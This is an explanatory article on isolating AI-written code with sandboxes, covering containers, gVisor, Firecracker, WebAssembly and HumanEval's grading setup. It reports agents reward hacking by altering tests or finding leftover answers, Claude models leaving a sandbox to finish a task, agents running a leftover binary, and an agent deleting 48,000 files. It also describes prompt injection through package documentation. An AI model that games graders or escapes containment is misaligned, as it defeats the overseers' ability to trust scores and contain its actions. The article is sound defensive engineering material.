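# Sandboxed code execution for AI agents: how model-written code is isolated in training and use

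## What running model-written code puts at risk

Sandboxed code execution means running a program inside a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what the program can read, change, use up and contact. The technique is older than language models. Web browsers, phones and programming contests all use it to run code from strangers, and AI companies and their customers now use it for code that language models write. A language model produces only text, so it can delete a file only when other software runs that text as a command. An agent is a model that works this way repeatedly, receiving the result of each command before it writes the next. Agents run code during training, during testing and in finished products.

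A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that converts dates. The agent lists the project's files, opens the one that looks faulty and runs the tests. They fail because a package, reusable code that someone else publishes, is missing. The agent installs the package from a public server, edits two files, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The model only writes the commands. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes each command to a command line and returns the output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes the same loop, in which the agent issues a command, sees the output and issues another until it submits its work.

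These commands run on a host, the machine and operating system underneath. To open a file or a network connection, a program on the host must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, processes and devices. It checks the permissions of the account that runs the program, but not who wrote the program or why. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands therefore have all the permissions of the developer who started the agent. So does the new package, since many packages run their authors' code during installation.

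Even during the small repair, a mistaken command run on the host could delete the developer's other projects or crash the operating system. On a shared server, it could also disrupt other people's work. The potential harm grows when many workloads share a machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains its agents, where one machine can hold up to 3,200 containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, but all the containers on a host share its kernel, so a kernel crash stops every one of them.

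Code with network access can reach a company's internal servers and the internet. Traffic that leaves the sandbox, called egress, can carry source code or customer data. Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system) are often stored in ordinary files, and a thief can use a copied key long after the sandbox is gone.

In training and testing, the grader also needs protection. This is the set of tests or the program that scores the agent's work, and it often runs close to where the agent works. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the sandbox that holds the project also runs the task's checks when the attempt ends. An agent that alters the tests, or finds the expected answer in a leftover file, can earn a high score without fixing the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the task's designers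 did not intend.

### Why training runs so much code

Huang and colleagues divide reinforcement learning into three stages. The first is the rollout, one complete attempt at a task, in which the current model reads files, runs commands and sees the results inside a sandbox. A grader then turns the outcome into a number, the reward. In *What Broke & Why*, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Finally, the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely, and the updated model tries again. *SERA* (2026) points out that the model in training generates the attempts itself. Because the code does not exist until the model writes it, nobody can inspect it in advance.

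One unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes a day and about 380,000 at once at its peak. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that DeepSeek trained this way, reports demand for millions of simultaneous sandboxes across the model's training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a smaller project that created more than 100,000 sandboxes for training and evaluation.

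In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Graviet, Pešut and colleagues at Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes, estimate the cost of a training run with one million rollouts of 150 actions each, or 150 million actions in total. An accident that occurs once in a million actions would happen about 150 times in such a run, and no team of people could approve each command.

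Their most realistic test resembles the date-converter case: it copies a project with a known bug, reads the source, applies a patch and runs the tests. After every rollout, the system has to preserve, reset or discard the sandbox. If one attempt left its repaired file behind, the next would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and the training program would still reward it.

### Where the harm comes from

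Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sorts the risks by their origin: the user, the model or an outside attacker.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A user may tell the agent to bypass an irritating check, or have it run a destructive command without understanding it. Limits on file access help most against carelessness, because a command cannot touch the rest of the disk if the sandbox exposes only the project folder. Limits on network access stop a malicious user from attacking other systems from the provider's machines. Neither limit can separate a deletion the user wants from one the user will regret if both are inside the project folder.

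Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic does not expect this risk to shrink on its own as models improve. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. Anthropic's Claude models have searched a project's recorded history for the answers to a coding test, and have left a sandbox to finish a task. DeepSeek's agents looked for leftover answers in the platform's files and logs.

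A simple oversight can leave a gap in a sandbox. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested agents in a sandbox without a compiler, so that they could not build the target program and would have to submit each candidate answer to a server for checking. But someone had left a compiled copy of the program in the archive for one of the ten tasks, and the agents executed it in 27 of 36 runs.

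Limits on file and network access help against such behaviour if the agent cannot change them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system that hides the project's history during the attempt and puts its network rules in a separate, more privileged process that the agent cannot control.

An outside attacker reaches the agent through what it reads, installs or connects to. In the date-converter case, the attacker might publish the missing package with harmful code in its installer. The attacker might also use prompt injection, writing instructions into the package's documentation that the agent then follows as if the developer had given them. The most important limits here are on outbound network traffic and secrets. Anthropic notes that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. This makes keeping secrets out especially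 useful, because the defender doesn't have to guess who will try to take them.

The source code cannot be kept from the agent, which must read it to do its job. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished "complete isolation", in which no information or control flows between compartments, from "confinement", in which a borrowed program may use data but cannot release it. A bug-fixing agent needs confinement, which becomes harder with every permitted connection, since a request for a package can also carry data out.

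Anthropic's scheme would place most plain accidents under model misbehaviour, but they need separate treatment. They involve no ingenuity, and a simple cap on storage, memory or processor time is often enough to deal with them. In a preliminary run for *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, the smallest model fell into a loop that filled the writable disk. The researchers then made the main file system read-only, left the task folder writable and capped two temporary storage areas at 8 and 2 gigabytes. One of DeepSeek's agents started a standard utility that prints the same line for ever, and the recorded output grew to tens of gigabytes.

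They would not have helped with another of DeepSeek's accidents, in which an agent's ordinary text search across the whole file system triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Giving each sandbox its own kernel contains that sort of crash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, during training, the system also counts a crash that the agent causes as a failed attempt.

Deleted files are the accident that most people would notice. SC Media UK (September 2026), which summarises a TechRadar story in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. The agent mistook links for ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. A sandbox that did not expose the live files would have prevented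 the loss, and a backup on another machine would have reduced it to an inconvenience.

Some harm gets past all these limits, because the work has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Suppose the agent's patch passes all the tests but converts dates before 1970 wrongly, and the developer deploys it. Customers get wrong dates even though the sandbox worked as intended. Human review, better tests and gradual release help defend against this. The sandbox also doesn't prevent damage to files the agent is allowed to change. Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude could still ruin a folder that a user has opened to it.

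A sandbox can reduce the risk from permitted actions by permitting fewer of them. Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reprint Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of this rule, "least privilege", which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder claim mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error, rather than preventing one.

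### The parts that have to work

Hardware and software enforce all these limits, and either can have flaws. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. A bug in one of these parts can let code escape the sandbox, while a bug elsewhere may spoil the work inside it. "Trusted" here means that the defender has to rely on these parts, whether or not they are reliable.

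The base depends on what the sandbox is protecting. If the aim is to keep code in a container away from the host, the base includes the host's whole kernel and the software that sets up the container. If the aim is an accurate reward, the base also includes the grader and every file it reads. DeepSeek keeps its training servers on a separate network from the sandboxes and sends all communication between them through one gateway, so the gateway is also part of the base.

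Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard reason for keeping protection mechanisms small. Normal use soon exposes a bug in date conversion, but not a hole in a protection mechanism, because normal use does not include attempts at improper access. Someone has to look for the hole, line by line if necessary, and that is practical only when the design is small and simple.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name, built at Amazon to run microVMs. These are small, fast-starting virtual machines that each have their own kernel and are separated from the host by processor hardware. Code in a container makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, while code in a microVM makes them to the microVM's kernel. That kernel is treated as untrusted, so a flaw in it does not by itself expose the host. The host's security depends instead on the processor,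 the part of Linux that manages virtual machines (about 120,000 lines of code) and the virtual machine monitor, a program that supplies the virtual disk and network. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines, while Firecracker has about 50,000, largely because it leaves out devices that Amazon's customers did not need.

The comparison slightly overstates Firecracker's advantage, because Firecracker still depends on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory management and storage. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted computing base. A line count also doesn't measure the number of flaws. Across Anthropic's products, the mature isolation software held, while a network filter that Anthropic wrote itself failed. Years of attack and repair seem to matter at least as much as the size of the code.

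How much a sandbox can restrict depends on the task. A single short program that reads some input and prints an answer needs no network, credentials or lasting files, so its sandbox can block nearly everything beyond that and stop the program after a few seconds. A whole software project needs packages, compilers, background services and files that persist over tens or hundreds of commands, in an environment enough like a real machine to run unmodified software. An agent on a person's own computer works on the original files, and the person wants its changes to stay. An agent that works with outside systems, for instance by sending email or updating a company database, acts on machines that the sandbox does not control. Once a permitted request leaves the sandbox, its effects are limited only by the receiving service and the permissions of the credential sent with it.

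## Isolation tools built before language models

Browser makers, hosting companies and cloud providers wrote most of the software that now isolates agents, and each tool's strengths still reflect the problem it was built to solve.

Opening a file shows how the tools differ. Suppose a Python script in the date-converter project tries to open `/work/dates.csv`. In a plain process, which is a running program without a sandbox, Python turns this into a system call. The kernel follows the path folder by folder, checks whether the developer's account may read the file, and returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file. The script then reads the file by passing that number to the kernel, which doesn't check the path again.

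The kernel grants access based on the user account, so even a bug-free kernel would also let the script open the developer's saved passwords.

### Limits on a single process

The oldest tool, chroot, appeared in 1979 during work on Version 7 of the Unix operating system. It changes which folder counts as the top of the file system for one process. If an operator confines the script to `/jail`, a request for `/work/dates.csv` leads to `/jail/work/dates.csv`, and the script cannot name a file outside `/jail`. Programmers used chroot to build and test software with a clean set of files. It does not restrict access to the network or other processes, or limit memory use, and on most systems a process with administrator rights can escape.

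By the mid-1990s, document viewers had become a security risk. Web browsers passed downloaded files to helper applications such as Ghostscript, which had more than 60,000 lines of code and ran a full programming language with access to the user's files. A downloaded document could therefore act as an untrusted program. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) described Janus, a separate process that monitored the viewer's system calls and blocked the dangerous ones. Janus relied on a Solaris tracing facility that debuggers use to stop and inspect another program.

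Janus blocked every system call unless a rule allowed it. It controlled file access almost entirely by checking the call that opens a file. Reads and writes could go unchecked because both need a file descriptor already returned by an approved open. In the example, Janus would pause the script when it tried to open `/work/dates.csv`, compare that path with the permitted ones, and either let the kernel carry out the call or make it fail.

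The older tracing interface on most Unix systems, ptrace, was poorly suited to sandboxing. Goldberg and colleagues complained that it stopped a program at every system call or at none, and that on many systems the watcher couldn't cancel a call without killing the program. The *Security Model* page in the documentation for gVisor, a later sandbox, describes two more weaknesses of ptrace sandboxes. First, an approved call still runs in the host's kernel, so it can trigger bugs there. Second, there is a race between the check and the use. When a program asks to open a file, the file's path sits in the program's own memory, and another thread can change it after the watcher checks it but before the kernel reads it. This can make the kernel open a file the watcher didn't approve.

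In 2005, Linux gained seccomp, a restriction built into the kernel. Andrea Arcangeli wrote it so that people could offer their spare computing time and run strangers' calculations safely. A process that switches seccomp on can't switch it off, and can then do little more than exit or read and write files that are already open. If it tries anything that isn't allowed, the kernel kills it. The date script would fail unless another program had already opened the file and passed it the descriptor.

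Seccomp-bpf, an extension from 2012, made the list of permitted calls adjustable. Before each system call, the kernel runs a small filter program on the call's number and arguments. An open request passes the file's path as a memory address, which the filter can't follow. The filter can therefore block all file opening, but it can't allow `dates.csv` and refuse a password file. This restriction avoids the race that undermined ptrace, but another mechanism must control access to individual files.

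A strict filter also breaks programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, according to Agache and colleagues, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224. A filter designed for one program may therefore stop another, while one that suits every program exposes most of the kernel. The slowdown from filtering is a smaller problem. gVisor (2024) measured the filters around its own sandbox during a build of Abseil, a C++ library, and estimated that better filters could save at most 3.4 seconds, or about 3.6% of the build time.

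Two more kernel features help separate programs that share a server. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the list of processes, the network interfaces or the arrangement of folders. Linux added namespaces one kind at a time from 2002, and by 2013 a process could have administrator rights inside its namespace and none outside. Control groups, added in 2008, cap the processor time and memory a group of processes can use. They stop a runaway script from using up resources that other programs need, which neither chroot nor a system-call filter can do. Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux, and Seatbelt on Apple's computers, apply related limits to programs on personal machines.

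### Containers share the host's kernel

A container applies these limits together. FreeBSD, a relative of Unix, introduced a similar feature called jails in 2000, after a small hosting company wanted to separate its own services cleanly from its customers'. Docker made containers popular on Linux from 2013 by adding the image, a convenient package that holds a program and all the files it needs. As Agache and colleagues point out, people now use "container" for both the package and the isolation, though other kinds of sandbox can run the same images.

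Docker's default tool, runc, starts a container by creating new namespaces, making the image's files the root file system, setting resource limits, loading a seccomp filter and launching the program. When the date script tries to open `/work/dates.csv`, the filter allows the call because almost every program opens files. The host's kernel looks up the path in the container's file system, where `/work` may be a project folder that the operator has mounted from the host. It then checks permissions and returns a file descriptor. The developer's saved passwords have no path in the container unless someone has also mounted the home folder.

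A namespace is a set of records inside the host's kernel, which still decides what the program can access. It therefore needs nothing extra to boot and barely slows the program down. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that opening and closing a file took 2.40 microseconds in a runc container and 2.04 outside one.

The same design means that any bug in the reachable part of the kernel can defeat the container. The gVisor project describes a workload in such a container as "only one system call away from host compromise". Dirty Cow, a well-known example, was a race in the kernel's memory management that let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system. Namespaces and control groups offer no protection once the kernel has failed, because they depend on it. Information can also leak across the container boundary without the kernel being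 compromised. Agache and colleagues cite two flaws from 2017 and 2018 in the status files through which Linux publishes information about running processes.

People disagree about whether containers are strong enough for agents. Cloud providers faced a similar question earlier, when they began to run small programs from many customers on the same machines. Google and Amazon used different methods to keep customers' code away from direct contact with the host's kernel.

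### gVisor answers system calls itself

Google released gVisor as open-source software in 2018. It is a user-space kernel, a program that handles most system calls itself, so that few reach the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux functions for files, memory, processes and networking in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When a program requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry returns it from its own table without involving the host's kernel.

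The Sentry never forwards a program's system call to the host. When it needs something from the host, it makes its own system call, and a seccomp filter limits which calls it can make. Young and colleagues found that in 2019 the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls and used only 55 different host calls to provide them.

Programs can run under gVisor without changes because it intercepts the ordinary system-call instruction. Early versions could do this with ptrace. Older ptrace sandboxes approved a call and then let it continue into the host's kernel, which gave the program a chance to change the call after approval. gVisor avoided this problem by never letting the intercepted call continue. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) announced a faster replacement for ptrace, which has since become the default. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, a seccomp rule makes the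 kernel send a signal to the program's thread instead of carrying out the call, and the signal hands control to gVisor. A third method uses the processor's virtualization features.

The Sentry receives the date script's request and looks up `/work/dates.csv` in its own record of the container's files. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry can handle the request alone. *Rootfs Overlay* (Ranjan, 2023) describes a layer that covers the container's main file system by default and keeps changes in memory.

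In the original design, the Sentry was not allowed to open host files. To reach a file in a connected host folder, it sent a request to a more trusted helper process, the Gofer, which opened the file and passed back a descriptor. This kept a compromised Sentry away from the host's file-opening code, but it was slow. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) describes the replacement, in which the Gofer gives the Sentry descriptors for the permitted folders at the start, and the Sentry opens files inside them with its own system calls. The filter refuses any open that would follow a link, and the Sentry runs in a kernel namespace where the file system is empty apart from what the Gofer has supplied.

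The Sentry applies its own checks first, and the host's kernel enforces the outer limit. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry gains control of a heavily restricted process and would need a second flaw, in the host's kernel, to escape. Ranjan acknowledges that the 2023 change relies less on the system-call filter and more on Linux's own separation of file systems. Operators can still switch the feature off and return to the older arrangement, according to the gVisor documentation.

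#### What gVisor costs

Young and colleagues measured gVisor in 2019 on a server with two 8-core Intel processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. Creating and destroying a container through Docker took 1.014 seconds with runc and 1.117 seconds with gVisor in its virtualization mode. The difference was small because Docker accounts for most of the start-up time.

Opening and closing a file on the host through the Gofer took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. Doing the same with a file in the Sentry's own memory took 28.4 microseconds, about 12 times as long as in an ordinary container. The test opened the same file 100,000 times and did nothing else, so few real programs would slow down that much. When the files were outside the sandbox, importing common Python libraries, which involves opening many small files, usually took two to four times as long as with runc.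 A one-gigabyte file downloaded at about a third of the normal speed.

These figures predate both Systrap and the new way of opening files. So do those in a 2021 account of gVisor at the Chinese company Ant, where interception took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a complete native call (gVisor, 2021). Ranjan reports that the 2023 file system more than doubled the speed of repeated requests for a file's details and cut the running time of some more realistic workloads by 12%. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), opening a network connection took roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence took roughly 20 to 40% longer. The agents there wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model, so the network delay is hard to notice.

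How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. Calculations run directly on the processor, so gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for a program that searches for prime numbers. Programs that mainly move data through files and network connections are delayed by each system call, and gVisor's *Production guide* warns of slowdowns for databases and for servers that distribute network traffic. The performance guide's charts are out of date. Replying to a user's question in Junior (2026), *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Zach Koopmans said the charts were about six years old and came from a slower method of intercepting system calls.

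#### Imitating Linux closely enough

Reimplementing Linux creates a second problem, because a program may depend on some detail that the reimplementation lacks. Before using gVisor to train agents, engineers at the Chinese company Tencent compared it with runc on 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks in more than a dozen languages (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026, *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*). With runc, 86.78% of the cases passed, compared with 85.18% with gVisor before repairs and 86.91% after them.

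The averages are nearly equal, but results differed between collections. In one collection of 7,046 cases, gVisor still passed about 65 fewer than runc after the repairs. In another, of 1,632 cases, it passed about 49 more. Even a perfect imitation of Linux should not outperform Linux, so unstable tests and differences in conditions probably explain part of the totals. The result supports gVisor as a practical substitute for most of these projects, but the remaining 0.13-point lead is not meaningful.

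Some of the faults were errors in gVisor. A small mistake in how it reported the state of open connections made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. A missing system call for copying parts of files broke tests in Syncthing, a file-synchronisation program. Other apparent faults had causes outside gVisor. A build of Thunderbird for Android often failed under gVisor because two steps interfered with each other, but it also failed in five of seven attempts under runc. gVisor's slower system calls had only made an existing race condition more likely to cause a failure. Tan and colleagues conclude that a failure under gVisor is weak evidence of a fault in gVisor until someone has run the same test without it.

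They also chose gVisor because it runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine, while they thought microVMs needed physical servers. A virtual machine can run inside another, but the extra layer slows it down.

### Firecracker gives each workload its own kernel

Amazon's Lambda service runs short programs, called functions, for hundreds of thousands of customers. At first, it used containers to separate each customer's functions and virtual machines to separate customers. Agache and colleagues found this wasteful, because workloads did not fit neatly into virtual machines of fixed size. Containers also still required a trade-off between security and compatibility, and customers could upload any Linux program. Amazon therefore wanted a virtual machine for each function, but ordinary virtual machines typically took seconds to start.

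Firecracker, which Amazon began using in 2018, creates microVMs. It depends on hardware virtualization, a set of processor features that let a second kernel, the guest, run with its own memory tables. The guest does most of its work at full speed, but certain operations, such as a request to a virtual device, make the processor stop the guest and return control to the host.

Inside a microVM, the date script's system call goes to the guest kernel. That kernel finds `/work/dates.csv` in a file system on a virtual disk, checks the permissions and returns a descriptor. If the file's contents aren't already in memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks that hold them, by number, from the virtual disk. Firecracker then reads those blocks from a disk image on the host and returns the data. The host never receives the file's name, and the only access decision made on the host is the operator's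 earlier choice of which disk image to attach.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel can therefore read everything in that image, including any passwords an operator left there, but needs another flaw to reach the host's other files. Agache and colleagues exposed only disk blocks because file systems are large and complicated programs, though sharing host folders directly would have been more convenient. Their virtual disk code came to about 1,400 lines.

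A wrapper called the jailer provides a second barrier behind the virtual machine in case Firecracker itself has a flaw. Before the guest starts, the jailer confines the Firecracker process using chroot, namespaces and seccomp, which are older tools for limiting processes. It allows the process 24 system calls, with further checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control requests.

#### Start-up time and memory

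Amazon says Firecracker starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds. Agache and colleagues tested it on a server with 48 processor cores and 384 gigabytes of memory, giving each microVM one virtual processor, 256 megabytes of memory and no network. They stopped timing when the guest kernel launched its first process, so the figure excludes the time to start Python or load a project. Adding a network interface increased the start time by about 20 milliseconds, and using Ubuntu's standard kernel instead of the stripped-down one increased it by 900 milliseconds.

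Even a 125-millisecond startup was too slow for Lambda when a customer was waiting, so each server kept a few microVMs ready. The number needed follows from Little's law in queueing theory, under which the average number of items in progress equals their arrival rate times the time each one takes. If a server needs 8 new microVMs a second and each takes 0.125 seconds to start, it must keep 8 × 0.125 = 1 in reserve. If each took one second, it would need 8.

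Memory overhead matters more when a machine holds thousands of workloads. Firecracker used about 3 megabytes for each microVM beyond the memory assigned to the guest, while QEMU, the larger virtual machine monitor, used about 131. A server with one terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 functions of 128 megabytes each. For that many functions, QEMU's overhead would take about another terabyte and Firecracker's about 24 gigabytes. These figures exclude the guest kernel's memory, which comes from each function's 128 megabytes.

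The simple design slowed disk and network access. In the 2020 tests, a guest could make about 13,000 small disk reads a second, although the hardware could handle more than 340,000. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Amazon expected to improve the disk speed and found the network speed sufficient for its own services.

In 2026, agent developers still choose Firecracker for similar reasons. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job a separate microVM, and puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Tencent Cloud (2026) advertises that its hardware-isolated product, Cube Sandbox, starts in under 60 milliseconds. Such delays hardly matter for a job that lasts an hour, but they matter more for very short programs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for a single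 Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. Its design relies on process limits and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds.

#### Compatibility and shared hardware

Firecracker's guest runs a real Linux kernel, so nearly all Linux software works. The only exceptions Agache and colleagues found were programs that need particular hardware. Firecracker can't start Windows without significant changes, and it omitted graphics processors and most other devices. Moving to Firecracker exposed small timing bugs in Amazon's own software and in a widely used networking library.

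Guests with separate kernels still share a physical processor. In a side-channel attack, one program infers another's secrets from traces in the hardware, such as how long a memory access takes. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers published in 2018, exploit the way processors start executing instructions before confirming that they should run. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop every attack of this kind with existing processors. Amazon turns off the feature that lets two programs run on one core at the same time, and avoids sharing memory and files between guests. Both measures reduce capacity somewhat.

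gVisor has the same exposure. It intercepts system calls, but the program's other instructions run directly on the processor, so gVisor leaves this defence to the host's kernel and the hardware.

### WebAssembly and V8 isolates

Browser makers isolated code by limiting what the language it is compiled to can express. In 2017 they adopted WebAssembly so that web pages could run software written in languages such as C++ at close to full speed. A compiler translates the program into a module for an imaginary processor that has no instruction for making a system call. A runtime on the user's machine then turns the module into real machine code.

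The module's memory is a block of bytes with addresses that start at 0. If the block holds M bytes, the module can access n bytes at address a only when a + n ≤ M. Otherwise the runtime stops it. With the usual 32-bit addresses, M can't exceed 4 gigabytes. A bug in the module can still corrupt data within the block, but if the runtime is correct, the module can't read or change anything outside the block.

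A WebAssembly module can affect things outside itself only through imports, which are functions that the module lists by name and the surrounding program supplies when the module starts. A module without an import for opening files cannot open a file. WASI, a standard introduced in 2019, defines a common set of imports for files, clocks and similar services outside the browser.

To run the date script this way, an operator loads a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly and grants it the folder `/work`. To open the file, Python calls an imported function with a handle for the folder and the name `dates.csv`. The runtime checks that the path, including any links along it, stays inside the granted folder. Then it makes an ordinary system call to the host's kernel and gives the module a descriptor. Because the runtime controls access, its compiler, memory checks and imported functions must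 all be free of relevant bugs. If the compiler leaves out one memory check, the module may be able to reach the rest of the runtime's process. Restricting that process or running it inside a microVM can contain the failure.

WebAssembly supports much less existing software than a Linux kernel does. C, C++ and Rust programs can compile to WebAssembly if they avoid unsupported system features, while Python and Ruby programs run through an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Pure Python libraries often work without changes. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, contains compiled C code and needs a special build. That build exists, but many less popular packages with compiled code have none. A test suite that launches a shell, a compiler or a database usually fails because standard WASI cannot start another process, so the date converter might run well even if its tests fail.

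V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, can also isolate code by running it in separate "isolates". Each isolate is an instance of the engine with its own memory for objects, and one operating-system process can hold many of them. Cloudflare, a company that runs servers close to internet users, has used isolates since 2017 to run customers' code without starting a container for each customer. An isolate usually starts within milliseconds because it has no kernel to boot.

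The JavaScript language has no built-in way to open files. A JavaScript version of the date script could open `dates.csv` only if the program embedding V8 supplied a function for it, and that program would check the path. Isolates run WebAssembly modules, JavaScript, and languages that translate into JavaScript, such as TypeScript. They can't run ordinary Linux programs, and JavaScript packages that contain machine code or expect full access to files and processes have to be replaced. Program judges accept dozens of languages, so they usually need a more general sandbox.

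Isolates that share a process also lack the hardware barrier that exists between processes, which makes Spectre attacks harder to contain. Agache and colleagues describe a trade-off between functionality and resistance to these attacks. Chrome itself now runs different websites in separate processes. For Lambda, Amazon rejected language-level isolation mainly because customers needed to run arbitrary Linux programs.

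### The boundaries compared

The start-up figures below come from different tests and include different steps, so they don't show that a microVM starts faster than a container. The container and gVisor figures include Docker's work and the removal of the container, while the Firecracker figure covers only the time before any application starts.

| Tool | Boundary and who decides on the file | Code that must be free of bugs | Start-up cost | Compatibility | Remaining weakness |
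|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process | Account permissions; the host's kernel decides | The host's kernel | Almost none | Everything the host supports | The program has all the account's permissions |
| Container | Namespaces and filters; the host's kernel decides | The host's kernel and the container's set-up software | 1.014 s with Docker, including removal (2019) | Nearly all Linux software, unless a filter blocks a call | One kernel bug can expose the host; shared processor |
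| gVisor | User-space kernel; the Sentry decides, within limits set by the host's kernel | The Sentry as first barrier; the host calls open to it as second | 1.117 s with Docker, including removal (2019) | Most Linux software, with occasional gaps and timing faults | Slow file and network access; shared processor |
| Firecracker microVM | Hardware virtualization; the guest kernel decides, within the attached disk | Processor, host virtualization code, Firecracker and the host services it uses | Under 125 ms to the guest's first process (2020) | Nearly all Linux software without special hardware | Side channels through the shared processor and memory |
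| WebAssembly | Bounded memory and imports; the runtime decides | The runtime, its compiler and the imported functions | No kernel to boot; loading an interpreter adds time | Programs and libraries with a WebAssembly build; usually no new processes | A runtime bug exposes its process; shared processor |
| V8 isolate | Separate object memory; the surrounding program decides | V8 and the functions that the surrounding program supplies | Usually milliseconds | JavaScript and WebAssembly; no ordinary Linux programs | Weak protection against Spectre within one process |

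## Running single programs in many languages, 2021 to 2025

In 2021 OpenAI put gVisor to a new use, grading programs that a language model had written. Until then, researchers had mostly graded such code without running it, so they needed no sandbox. They compared its text with a reference answer, often using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share.

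A program's resemblance to a reference solution is a poor guide to whether it works. Changing `<` to `<=` can make a program wrong, and a correct program may share almost no text with the reference. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. They plotted the BLEU scores, which measure textual overlap with a reference, of its correct and incorrect answers to four randomly chosen problems. The two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

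They therefore graded each answer by running it against unit tests, which are small checks that call a function with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Researchers translating code between languages had already begun to do this. But the practice spread slowly, and two years later Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) still complained in *xCodeEval* that most evaluations measured overlapping text.

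### HumanEval and its sandbox

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the body. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published problems.

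A model gives different answers to the same problem on different attempts, so Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, they generated n answers to a problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. If 3 of 10 answers are correct, then pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The reported score is the average over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer each and 70.2% with 100, while GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, solved none.

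Computing the measure with 200 answers to each of 164 problems requires running 32,800 programs. A sample run of that size in OpenAI's *human-eval*, the public release of the problems and grading software, took 16 minutes, or about 34 programs a second.

Chen and colleagues avoided running these programs directly on a server because generated programs are often wrong and the intent of public code is unknown. Some programs on GitHub are malicious, and a model that learns from them might reproduce what they do. The sandbox had to stop a program from altering the host or its network, leaving something running afterward, reaching sensitive resources, or sending data out. gVisor protected the host, and firewall rules blocked every connection in or out except those that controlled the experiment.

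Users of the public release of HumanEval must supply their own sandbox. OpenAI disabled the line that runs the generated code so that users would have to find it and read the warning beside it before running anything. The software also includes a function that switches off some destructive Python operations, such as deleting files or killing other processes. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a comment stating that this function "is NOT a security sandbox". The function keeps programs from disrupting the test by accident, but code written to evade it can reach the same operations in other ways. EvalScope, a more recent evaluation tool, requires a sandbox for HumanEval and supplies a container image with Python 3.11.

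OpenAI also says in its instructions that correct programs may fail if the machine runs short of memory. This problem became more serious as the number of languages grew.

### From one language to dozens

HumanEval tested only Python. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) converted it and MBPP, another Python collection, into 18 more languages, including C++, Java, Bash and Racket. Each language has its own translator of about 200 lines, which converts the function's header, description and tests. The function body doesn't need translating because the model writes it.

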